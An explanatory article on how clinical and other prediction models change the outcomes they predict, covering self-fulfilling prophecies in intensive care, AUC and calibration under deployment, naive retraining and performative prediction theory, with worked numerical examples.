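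Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would show more directly whether a model still predicts well, though Ansari and colleagues see ethical objections to this once clinicians rely on the model. Without that evidence, a hospital may think the model is getting worse when its alerts are helping to prevent the outcomes it predicts, and may then retrain it on outcomes that treatment has altered.

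A good estimate of the treatment's effect helps, but drift can change that effect too. Suppose that flagged patients' untreated risk falls from 40% to 30% and treatment still halves it. The hospital observes a risk of 15%. If it still assumes that treatment lowers risk by 20 points, it calculates a corrected predictive value of 35% and misses half of the 10-point decline.

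## Predictions that bring about what they predict

A self-fulfilling prediction prompts action that makes the predicted outcome more likely. On the ward, effective treatment made a good alert look inaccurate. Self-fulfilling predictions can have the opposite effect, making a model look accurate even when it is wrong or leads to worse care.

Charging risky borrowers higher interest can cause the defaults a bank predicts, as *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) notes. Suppose that 10 of a bank's 100 applicants would default at its ordinary rate, but its model predicts 20. The bank raises the rate for all 100, and the extra cost pushes another 10 into default. The bank's records now match the prediction, although the model's estimate was twice the applicants' actual risk at the ordinary rate. Refusing the loans could have a similar effect, because applicants who cannot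 borrow may be more likely to become insolvent, as *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) points out.

One proposed test is to assign predictions at random before anyone builds a model, so that any systematic difference in outcomes must come from the predictions. The proposed formula gives a sample size of about 98 loan applicants per group for distinguishing a default rate of 10% from one of 20%. At that size the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss it about half the time. A bank would need roughly twice as many applicants for an 80% chance of detecting it.

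### Life support after a poor forecast

In intensive care, a self-fulfilling prediction can lead to a patient's death. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well have been reasonable, but Hans would have died after the withdrawal whether or not he could have recovered. His death is therefore not evidence that the prediction was right, and if it was wrong, his doctors cannot learn from the mistake.

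Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many deaths might conceal such a mistake. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one centre, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died from organ failure or another arrest when doctors may have held back some treatments. Thirty-eight experts, working in small groups, estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if full treatment had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 64% of cases, but all the experts did so in only 16%.

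The result depends heavily on the threshold. At least one expert saw a 10% chance of recovery in only 14% of cases. Nobody can check these estimates, and the experts had learned from patients whose deaths followed withdrawal. From the records alone, the share of all patients who could have recovered could be anywhere from 26%, the share who woke and left hospital, to 86%, which assumes that every patient with an uncertain outcome could have recovered.

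Patients whose life support continues provide better evidence. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients in Germany who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest. The study excluded anyone whose life support ended within four weeks. In the first week, 24 patients lacked pupil and corneal reflexes, a standard sign of a poor prognosis, yet 5 of them had a good outcome a year later. If doctors had withdrawn life support from all 24, the sign would have appeared infallible.

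Repeating and combining the tests removed these errors. None of the 16 patients with at least two unfavourable signs in the second-week assessment had a good outcome. Sixteen patients are too few to rule out a recovery rate of one in five, but larger cohorts in South Korea and Italy also had no false alarms when two recommended signs both indicated a poor outcome. This suggests that careful, later forecasts reflect real brain damage, not just decisions to withdraw treatment. Early forecasts are more doubtful. At the centre that Elmer and colleagues studied, half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis happened within 76 hours of the arrest.

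A prediction model can turn decisions to withhold treatment into a lasting rule. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore withholds ECMO from such patients from 2020 to 2025, and more of them die. After retraining on data from those years, the model predicts 0% survival. ECMO may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital has stopped collecting the data that would show it.

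*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This could weaken the loop, but it would not show how the excluded patients would have fared on ECMO. It also suggests learning from patients who were treated despite a poor forecast. But doctors may have treated those patients for reasons missing from the records, so they may not be exchangeable with the patients who were excluded.

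### A harmful model whose AUC rises

A model can harm patients while its AUC holds steady or rises. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Experts advise the centre to treat fewer of them because of the side effects, so it decides to reserve treatment for those likely to live longest.

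Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts lower survival for them and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in the formal version of the example slow-growing ones do not respond at all, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients it was helping.

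The table shows how this could look with 100 patients of each kind. The numbers are invented.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (old policy) | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing (new policy) | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Only fast-growing | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |

When a model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity (here, the share of survivors who had the higher score) and its specificity (the share of non-survivors who had the lower score). Both are 60% under the old policy. Under the new one, sensitivity is 75% (60/80) and specificity is 67% (80/120). The AUC rises because 20 more patients die, all of whom had the lower score. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would have halved the centre's use of radiotherapy with no additional deaths.

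Doctors do withhold treatment because of a poor predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This can be the right decision if treatment would not help those patients, but an accurate survival forecast does not show whether it would. Patients may also get less care rather than none. In a hypothetical example from an expert comment published by the Science Media Centre, patients with a poor predicted recovery get less physiotherapy and encouragement, and then recover more slowly.

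### Definitions, assumptions and the main theorem

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes under the model-based policy than under the earlier one. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning, since it includes models that have no effect at all. It also concerns only how well the model ranks cases. The bank in the earlier example had a single risk group, so its model's AUC would be 0.5 both before and after deployment, and would not reflect the extra defaults.

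The argument rests on these assumptions:

- The treatment, the outcome and the one feature the model uses each have two possible values, such as fast or slow growth.
- The earlier policy was constant: doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- The new policy treats patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and this separates the two groups.
- The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

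The argument also depends on the assumption that each group would respond to treatment, or to the lack of it, as it did before. Under these assumptions, only one group's care and outcomes can change.

The main theorem is that, under these assumptions, a non-trivial set of models is both harmful and self-fulfilling. A supporting result identifies many of these models and applies when each group includes patients with and without the predicted outcome. In that case, the AUC cannot fall if treatment doesn't make the outcome less likely in either group, and it must fall if treatment makes the outcome less likely in both.

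For a model that predicts survival, any treatment that helps both groups meets the condition for a stable or rising AUC. If doctors previously treated everyone, the new policy harms the group with the poorer prognosis by withholding an effective treatment, yet the AUC rises. This can happen however accurate the model was before deployment, so a strong validation study does not rule it out.

### What a change in AUC means

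The AUC rises when outcomes in the two groups move further apart. Whether this is good depends on which group changed and whether the predicted outcome is desirable. The table lists the eight possible combinations, excluding cases where outcomes do not change.

| Predicted outcome | Treated before | What the new policy changes | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, such as survival | Everyone | Patients with a poor prognosis lose treatment | Harm | Benefit |
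| Desirable, such as survival | No one | Patients with a good prognosis gain treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Everyone | Low-risk patients lose treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | No one | High-risk patients gain treatment | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre belongs in the top row because its AUC could rise only if patients with a poor prognosis did even worse. In the hypothetical ward, nobody had the treatment before the alert, and the AUC fell because treatment helped the high-risk patients, so the ward belongs in the bottom row.

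van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to look back for harm from a model that a hospital deployed without proper evaluation. They do not recommend it for assessing new models. Its weakest assumption is the constant earlier policy, since doctors usually treat some patients and not others.

Suppose the cancer centre used to treat a random half of each group, and 50 patients survived in the slow-growing group and 25 in the fast-growing group. If it now treats only the slow-growing group, and 60 patients survive in that group and 20 in the other, the total rises from 75 to 80. If the earlier figures had been 55 and 30, the total would fall from 85 to 80. The AUC rises in both cases, so the centre cannot tell from it whether the policy saved lives overall.

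The definition of harm also covers only the predicted outcome. A patient who no longer receives radiotherapy avoids its side effects, but a survival model does not include this benefit. When a treatment is scarce, some patients must go without it, so the centre needs to compare different ways of allocating the same number of treatments, as well as comparing the new policy with treating everyone.

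### The numerical experiments

The researchers calculated how the AUC would change under many combinations of assumptions (details are in the 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, which has the same title as the published article). One group made up 20% or 50% of patients, and treatment could multiply the odds of the outcome in one group by anything from 0.4 to 2.5. The effect in the other group could be stronger, weaker or in the opposite direction.

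Excluding cases in which the two groups had the same risk before deployment left 4,632 combinations. The AUC always rose in the 1,560 where treatment made the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, and always fell in the 1,508 where treatment made it less likely in both. The preprint's table of counts reverses these two column headings, contradicting its theorem. The AUC rose in 244 of the 764 combinations where treatment had opposite effects in the two groups.

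Some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC. Harm did not require an extreme treatment effect or a large difference in how the groups responded. But the combinations come from a grid of invented values, so the counts do not measure how often hospitals deploy harmful models.

### When calibration stays the same

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% should have the outcome. At the cancer centre, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived under the new policy. A calibration check would have detected the change that the rising AUC concealed.

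van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. If a model is calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, then in each group either the treatment policy did not change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

The proof is short. Let f(x) be the model's prediction for group x, and let μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) be the group's actual outcome rates under the old and new policies. Because each group has its own score, calibration before deployment means f(x) = μ₀(x), and calibration afterwards means f(x) = μ₁(x). The two outcome rates must therefore be equal. The difference between them is also:

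**μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) = [π₁(x) − π₀(x)] × [P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1), x) − P(Y = 1 | do(T = 0), x)]**

Here π₀(x) is 1 if the old policy treats the group and 0 if it does not, and π₁(x) is defined the same way for the new policy. The expression in the second pair of brackets is the treatment's effect. For the fast-growing tumours, the difference is (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.20) = −0.20. The difference can be zero only if the policy stayed the same or the treatment has no effect.

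The algebra is correct, but calling such a model "useless" is an overstatement. If the cancer centre had withdrawn radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, and the model would have remained calibrated. Yet 100 patients would have avoided a treatment that did not help them, which is what the experts wanted.

The proof also depends on each group having its own score. A real model often gives the same score to patients who respond differently to treatment. If a new treatment saves 10 patients with a given score and kills 10 others with that score, calibration does not change. A weaker result still holds with any number of features. If the patient mix is the same and the model is calibrated in both periods, the total number of outcomes must also be the same, because it equals the sum of the predicted probabilities. But the total can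 stay the same even when some patients benefit and others are harmed.

Drift can break even this link between calibration and the model's effect. Suppose the flagged patients on the ward become frailer in ways the model does not record, and their untreated risk rises from 40% to 80%. If treatment still halves the risk, 40% will deteriorate, as the model predicts. Treatment now prevents 40 deteriorations per 100 flagged patients, but the model's calibration looks as if nothing has changed.

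Calibration after deployment is even less informative on its own. The bank's model matched the defaults that its high interest rates helped to cause, and the retrained ECMO model could match the deaths that followed its own exclusions. Perdomo and colleagues show that a performatively stable model, which retraining would leave unchanged, is calibrated to the outcomes its own use produces. A hospital that wants to check for harm using calibration should therefore keep the original model's predictions, because retraining can remove the gap between predictions and outcomes that would have revealed the harm.

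A loss of calibration is still a useful warning. If the original model fitted well and neither the patients nor their response to treatment has changed, the gap between predicted and observed outcomes equals the effect of changing the policy. At the cancer centre, that gap is a shortfall of 20 percentage points in survival. If those conditions may not hold, the hospital needs other evidence to separate the policy's effect from drift.

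### Comparing outcomes under the two policies

van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend shifting the focus of monitoring from predictive performance to changes in treatment and patient outcomes. They find that guidance from the United States Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency calls for monitoring after deployment but concentrates mostly on predictive performance. The cancer centre would learn more by comparing how many patients received radiotherapy, how many were alive at six months, and how many had serious side effects under each policy.

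In the original example, this comparison would show the number of survivors falling from 100 to 80 while the AUC rose. Other changes in care could affect a before-and-after comparison, so a trial that randomly gives only some clinicians access to the model would provide stronger evidence.

The centre should also compare outcomes within groups it has chosen in advance. Under the theorem's assumptions, a policy that harms one group must also worsen the average, because the other group's outcomes do not change. With a mixed earlier policy, the average can improve even though one group is harmed. When total survivors rose from 75 to 80, the slow-growing group gained 10 survivors and the fast-growing group lost 5.

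## Retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced

Suppose the ward's alert goes off whenever a patient's predicted risk is 25% or more. The original model gives the 100 sickest patients a risk of 40%, staff treat them all, and 20 deteriorate. At the end of the year, the hospital fits a new model to the year's records. The new model gives similar patients a risk of 20%, which is below the threshold, so staff treat none of them and 40 deteriorate. The model fitted to that year's records predicts 40% again, and the alerts return.

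| Year | Predicted risk | Alert | Patients who deteriorate (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40 |

Each model fits the records it learned from, but its predictions are off by 20 percentage points in use. Over the four years, 120 patients deteriorate, compared with 80 if the hospital had kept the original model.

The alternation occurs because the 25% threshold lies between the treated and untreated risks. With a threshold of 15%, the retrained model's prediction of 20% would still trigger alerts, and later models would keep predicting 20%.

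Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call it "naive updating" when a hospital fits a new model to recent records and replaces the old model with it, as if nobody had acted on the old model's predictions. They compare this to a vaccination campaign that makes influenza rare, after which a new risk assessment suggests that nobody needs the vaccine. Naive updating does no harm if nobody acts on the predictions, for example if doctors use EuroSCORE II, which predicts the risk of heart surgery, only to tell patients their prognosis.

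### When treatment rises with the score

Staff may respond to the score itself instead of a threshold. Suppose they give more treatment to patients with higher scores, so that treatment lowers a patient's risk by half the score. A score of 40% then lowers the risk by 20 points and a score of 20% lowers it by 10. If z is the score that the current model gives to the 100 sickest patients, the share of them who deteriorate, and therefore the score that the next model learns, is:

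**h(z) = 0.4 − 0.5z**

The first model gives a score of 0.40, and the retrained models that follow give 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.275. The scores settle at 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27, where h(z) = z. The final model is accurate, since it predicts 27% and 27% of the patients deteriorate. But their untreated risk is still 40%, and only 20% deteriorated under the first model. Staff now give a third less treatment than they did under that model, and about seven more patients in every 100 deteriorate. The hospital never decided to make this change, though it might have accepted it if it were short of nurses.

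Liley and colleagues study the general version of this process. Some of a patient's features are fixed, such as age. Staff can change others, such as medication, and the records may omit some, such as heart function. Staff respond to the score by changing what they can, and the altered features determine the outcome. If ρₑ is the score from the model trained in period e, then ρₑ = h(ρₑ₋₁), where h combines the staff's response to the score with the effect of that response on risk.

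They assume that a higher score brings more intervention and that more intervention lowers risk. The function h therefore slopes downwards, and exactly one score z₀ satisfies h(z₀) = z₀. Their theorem has two parts:

- If the slope of h at z₀ is −1 or steeper, successive scores do not converge unless the first one happens to equal z₀. They approach a permanent alternation between two values.
- If interventions respond weakly enough to the score, and risk responds weakly enough to interventions, successive scores converge. The formal condition keeps a combined measure of the two responses below 1.

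In the ward example the slope is −0.5, so each retraining halves the score's distance from z₀ and moves the score to the other side of it. If treatment lowered risk by the whole score, the slope would be −1 and the scores would alternate between 0.40 and zero. The theorem assumes smooth responses, so it does not cover the 25% threshold, where a tiny change in the score can double the number of deteriorations.

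These results assume favourable conditions, in which each model estimates the observed risk perfectly, new patients arrive in every period, and neither the patient population nor the staff's habits change. Hospitals usually retrain because the population or the habits have changed. Liley and colleagues point out that naive updating treats every error in the old model as a sign of such change, including errors caused by the model's own influence.

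The hospital could instead keep the old model and add the new one. The retrained model's 20% is a correct estimate of the risk that remains after staff have acted on the first alert, and it is misleading only if the hospital removes that alert. In this scheme, which Liley and colleagues call "successive adjuvancy", staff would treat patients according to the original score, then use the new score to decide on further treatment. In a simplified setting, they prove that repeated rounds can bring everyone towards the same level of risk. However, this may require unlimited treatment, and under some plausible rules for responding to the score, the predictions become chaotic.

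### Why a better method can give a worse model

Naive updating can also make a better model look worse. Liley and colleagues construct an example in which a patient's true risk rises smoothly with the sum of two features. The first model is crude and assigns a risk of about 73% to everyone with a sum above zero and 20% to everyone else. The second is a logistic regression, which has the right form for this problem. Error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true risks.

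| Model and setting | Average error |
|---|---|
| Crude model, nobody intervenes | 0.124 |
| Logistic regression, nobody intervenes | 0.056 |
| Logistic regression, after staff act on the crude model | 0.197 |

The better method halves the error if nobody intervenes, but after staff have acted on the crude model, it appears to do worse than the model it replaces. This happens because staff in the example move resources from patients with low scores to patients with high ones, which changes their risk. Risk rises to about 86% for patients just below the cut-off, who lose care, and falls to about 20% for those just above it, who gain care. Logistic regression cannot fit this sudden drop in the middle of a rising curve.

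A hospital that saw only the first and last figures would probably keep the crude model. Liley and colleagues recommend fitting both methods to records from the same period before choosing between them, so that the interventions affect both equally. They also suggest a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients whose scores staff never see.

### Simulated retraining in intensive care

These examples use invented patients. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the same process using the records of 130,000 patients. The records came from intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and from five Mount Sinai hospitals in New York.

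The researchers could not observe how a deployed model would have changed these patients' care, so they altered the recorded outcomes. For a chosen share of correct warnings, they changed a death to a survival, as if staff had acted on the warning and prevented the death. They called this share the effective intervention rate and varied it from zero to 75%. For 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk, they also recorded the bad outcome instead, as if staff had relied on the low score and paid too little attention.

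They tested three scenarios.

**Retraining the same model.** The researchers divided the Boston records into ten equal periods and, after each one, retrained a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care. Each time, they set its threshold to catch 90% of deaths. At an effective intervention rate of only 5%, one retraining reduced specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, a relative loss of 39%. Among 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. The AUC fell less, from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance levelled off after one or two more retrainings. The journal version, published in 2023, reports a 9% to 39% loss of specificity after one retraining.

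The 39% probably overstates the usual damage, because it comes from a period when specificity was unusually low even without the model's influence. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at an intervention rate of 5%, and to 0.41 at a rate of 50%. So a tenfold increase in successful interventions raised the average loss only from 20% to about 31%.

The assumed neglect may explain part of this pattern. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would die, and a model that catches 90 of the deaths and correctly clears 450 of the 900 survivors. A 5% intervention rate prevents four or five deaths, and 1% neglect adds four or five, all among patients with low scores. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the hospital has to lower the threshold, which causes many more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues argue that retraining impairs the model even without neglect, but at the lowest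 intervention rate the two causes are similar in size.

**Building a model for a linked outcome.** Acute kidney injury can lead to death, so a model that prevents kidney injuries also prevents some deaths. The researchers simulated the use of a kidney model at Mount Sinai and then trained a new model of death on the altered records. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. At a 50% intervention rate, use of the kidney model removed 185 of these deaths from the records, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. Its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, so a developer who checked only the AUC would miss most of the damage. A model could therefore distort the records that developers use to train a model of a different outcome.

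When staff use several models at once, acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition, and other predictions made from the earlier measurements may no longer apply. In a simulation that ran the kidney and death models together, the number of invalid predictions grew steeply as staff acted on more of them. When staff acted on 10% of correct warnings, 259 of 23,053 predictions became invalid, compared with more than 12,800 when they acted on 75%. However, the simulation counted a patient's other predictions as invalid as soon as staff acted on one, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

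Vaid and colleagues tried two repairs for the retraining problems. In one, they gave the model information about which patients had received care because of a prediction, and in the other, they removed those patients from the training data. In the first scenario, the repairs mostly restored the balance between precision and sensitivity, but not specificity. In the second scenario, the repairs helped to varying degrees at low intervention rates and made no noticeable difference at high ones.

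Neither repair would help on the ward, because staff treat every high-risk patient and no one else. Both also require records of when staff acted on a prediction, which Vaid and colleagues urge hospitals to start keeping. Without them, a developer might have to exclude every patient the model had flagged.

Leaving a model alone is also unsafe, because patients and care change anyway. The simulation shows that retraining can do harm, but it does not compare that harm with the harm from using an outdated model in a particular hospital.

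### False positives and clinicians' trust

When treatment works, correct warnings can look like false alarms in the records. Clinicians who trust a model too much can cause the opposite error. Suppose the ward alert predicts sepsis, and the recorded outcome is a diagnosis made by staff who have seen the alert. Of 100 flagged patients, 40 have sepsis. If staff defer to the alert and also diagnose sepsis in half of the other 60, the records will show 70 cases. The retrained model will predict a 70% risk for similar patients, which may lead staff to defer to it more often.

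In this loop, the model's false positives become positive examples for the next model, so retraining raises the predicted risk instead of lowering it. Both kinds of error can occur on the same ward. Effective treatment would remove some real cases from the records while excessive trust in the model added false ones, and the total number of recorded cases might look normal.

How much this matters depends on how often clinicians follow a wrong prediction. Vaid and colleagues criticise earlier work on feedback loops for assuming that physicians rigidly follow wrong predictions and neglect patients on an unrealistic scale. They found damage under much milder assumptions in their own simulation, though it covered prevented outcomes and neglect, not mistaken diagnoses.

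### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues give a general theory of performative prediction, in which a deployed model changes the data it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, such as the coefficients of a regression. The distribution map D assigns each model θ a distribution D(θ), which is the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when the model is in use. On the ward with the 25% threshold, D assigns a 20% rate of deterioration to any model that triggers the alert and a 40% rate to any model that does not.

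A loss function ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a case Z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that the model itself induces:

**PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)**

The model appears twice in this formula because it determines both the predictions and the data. Retraining accounts only for the model's effect on the predictions. It holds the data fixed at D(θₜ), the distribution induced by the current model, and searches for the model that predicts those data best.

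A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it induces returns the same model. It has the lowest loss of any model on that data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that model would induce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins. Each coin has a visible mark X, either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that it will land heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the part of the bias that exists without any prediction and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome.

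Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. Before anyone deploys a model, coins marked +1 land heads 70% of the time, so ordinary training gives θ = 0.20. Deploying that model raises that share to 74%. Retraining after each deployment gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

The performative risk, using squared error, works out as:

**PR(θ) = 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²**

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33.

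| Model | θ | Predicted heads, coins marked +1 | Actual heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's probabilities are exactly right, but the optimal model has a lower loss even though it exaggerates by almost seven percentage points. Its exaggeration makes the coins more predictable. A coin that lands heads 77% of the time is easier to predict than one that lands heads 75% of the time, and this gain outweighs the error in the stated probability. Retraining would never settle on the optimal model, because if someone deployed it, the next round of training would correct the exaggeration.

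Optimal models are also harder to recognise than stable ones. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that an organisation can check whether a model is stable using only the data that model induces. To check whether it is optimal, the organisation would need to know how every other candidate would perform on the data that candidate would induce, and it has never deployed most of those candidates.

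### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the model's influence is weak enough. Their condition involves three quantities.

- **Sensitivity (ε)** limits how far the data can shift when the model changes. If two models differ by a distance d, the distributions they induce differ by at most εd. The theorem measures this with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
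- **Smoothness (β)** limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data shift.
- **Strong convexity (γ)** is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The sharper the curve, the less its lowest point moves when the slope changes.

Suppose the hospital retrains from two starting models that are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most βεd, and the two retrained models differ by at most βεd/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance by at most εβ/γ. When **ε < γ/β**, this factor is below 1, so repeated retraining leads to the same stable model from any starting point.

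In the example where treatment rises with the score, a loss of half the squared error gives β = γ = 1, and ε is 0.5. Each retraining halves the score's distance from its final value, so four retrainings bring it within one percentage point.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A treatment threshold breaks the condition on sensitivity, because a tiny change in the score can cause a large change in outcomes. On the ward, predictions of 25% or more lead to a rate of 20%, while lower predictions, even 24.9%, lead to a rate of 40%. No stable model exists in this case, because no prediction matches the rate it produces.

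Thresholds are also common outside hospitals. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off can receive extra help, and the graduation rate jumps at that cut-off.

### A stable model with the highest risk

When predictions have only a weak influence, stable and optimal models are often close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this bound can be too loose to be useful, by constructing a problem in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

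In a simple version, θ can be any number from −1 to 1, and deploying θ produces the outcome z = 0.75θ. The loss is ½θ² − θz. For any fixed z, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting from 1, θ falls to 0.75, then to about 0.56, and approaches zero, which is the only stable model.

Substituting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives a performative risk of −0.25θ². The risk is zero for the stable model and −0.25 for the models at 1 and −1. Every retraining therefore raises the risk, although each new model is the best for the data the hospital or company has just collected.

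The example depends on an unusual loss, ½θ² − θz. This equals ½(θ − z)² − ½z², so it penalises errors and also rewards large outcomes, whether positive or negative. If the loss were squared error alone, the stable model would have no error and would be the best choice. The example meets all the conditions that guarantee convergence, so it shows that those conditions do not guarantee a low loss, but it does not show that retraining usually picks the worst predictor.

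Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an online echo chamber, who hears only opinions that their own opinions helped produce. They suggest estimating how the data would change under different models, then choosing the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. The hospital would therefore need to estimate the effect of its predictions, which ordinary retraining does not do.

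### Retraining when a model's influence is strong

Many platforms influence their data too strongly for the convergence theorem to apply. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) argues that retraining can still recover something useful. Its example is a video service that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with the highest predictions more prominently. Average watch time is αf\*(X) + βh(X), where f\*(X) is the video's quality, h(X) is the current prediction, and α and β are their weights.

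Each retraining multiplies the influence of the starting model by β. If β is 0.9 and α is 0.1, about 22 retrainings remove 90% of any initial favouritism, and the predictions approach the videos' quality. If β is above 1, the predictions grow without limit. The service can prevent this by adding a penalty δ on large predictions, which changes the multiplier to β/(1 + δ). The predictions then have the wrong scale but still rank the videos by quality.

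A correct ranking is enough for a video service, but the ward compares each score with a threshold, so the scale matters. The ranking can also fail if people respond to the prediction in different ways. Suppose one group of patients has an untreated risk of 40%, and treatment lowers their risk by 0.8 times the score. Another group has an untreated risk of 30%, and treatment lowers their risk by 0.2 times the score. With retraining, the scores settle at 22% for the first group and 25% for the second. The patients who most need treatment end up with the lower score because treatment helps them more, much like the asthma patients in the pneumonia model.

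The sequence of models can also reveal how strong the feedback is. The ward's first three scores, when treatment rises with the score, were 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30. Hardt's formula divides the second change by the first:

**β = (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.20 − 0.40) = −0.5**

The part of the outcome that does not depend on the model is then 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40. This is the untreated risk, which the hospital has calculated without leaving anyone untreated.

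But this works only if the response is linear and nothing else changes between retrainings. If the untreated risk fell to 36% after the first retraining, the third score would be 0.26 instead of 0.30, and the formula would give β = −0.3 and an untreated risk of 32%. Hardt shows that when conditions vary over time, consecutive changes don't isolate the feedback without further assumptions.

### Mixtures of models

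*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a model's influence is strong enough to push εβ/γ slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Both problems are among the hardest in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but computer scientists doubt that any efficient method can always find one for the hardest of them. The result holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the model.

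This result concerns the worst case, and the difficulty comes from having many parameters. For a single score that varies smoothly, a hospital could repeatedly try the midpoint between a score that proved too high and one that proved too low. A stronger penalty can also bring a problem back below the limit, as in the video example, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it may remove the solutions anyone would want.

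The second result avoids the difficulty by using more than one model. Farina and Perdomo consider an organisation that picks a model at random from a collection each time it makes a prediction. The collection is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the whole collection produces. The organisation would then have no reason to replace the collection after retraining on those data.

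They prove that a wide range of ordinary learning methods produce such a collection. A method's regret is the total loss of the models it used, minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, over the same data. A method is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If such a method produces T models, choosing among them with equal probability gives a mixture stable to within Regret/T.

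The proof relies on the guarantee of no-regret methods, which holds even against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the data. Data that react to a model can be no worse than data chosen by such an adversary, so the guarantee holds for any distribution map, including one with thresholds. Averaging the regret over all T rounds gives almost exactly the definition of a stable mixture. The remaining difference comes from random sampling and averages out.

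Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest period, is a no-regret method for squared error. Suppose the hospital starts with one year of records from untreated patients on the ward with the 25% threshold, and adds each new year's records to the pool.

| Year | Average risk in the pooled records | Alert | Deteriorations (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | 30% | Yes | 20 |
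| 3 | 26.7% | Yes | 20 |
| 4 | 25% | Yes | 20 |
| 5 | 24% | No | 40 |
| 6 | 26.7% | Yes | 20 |

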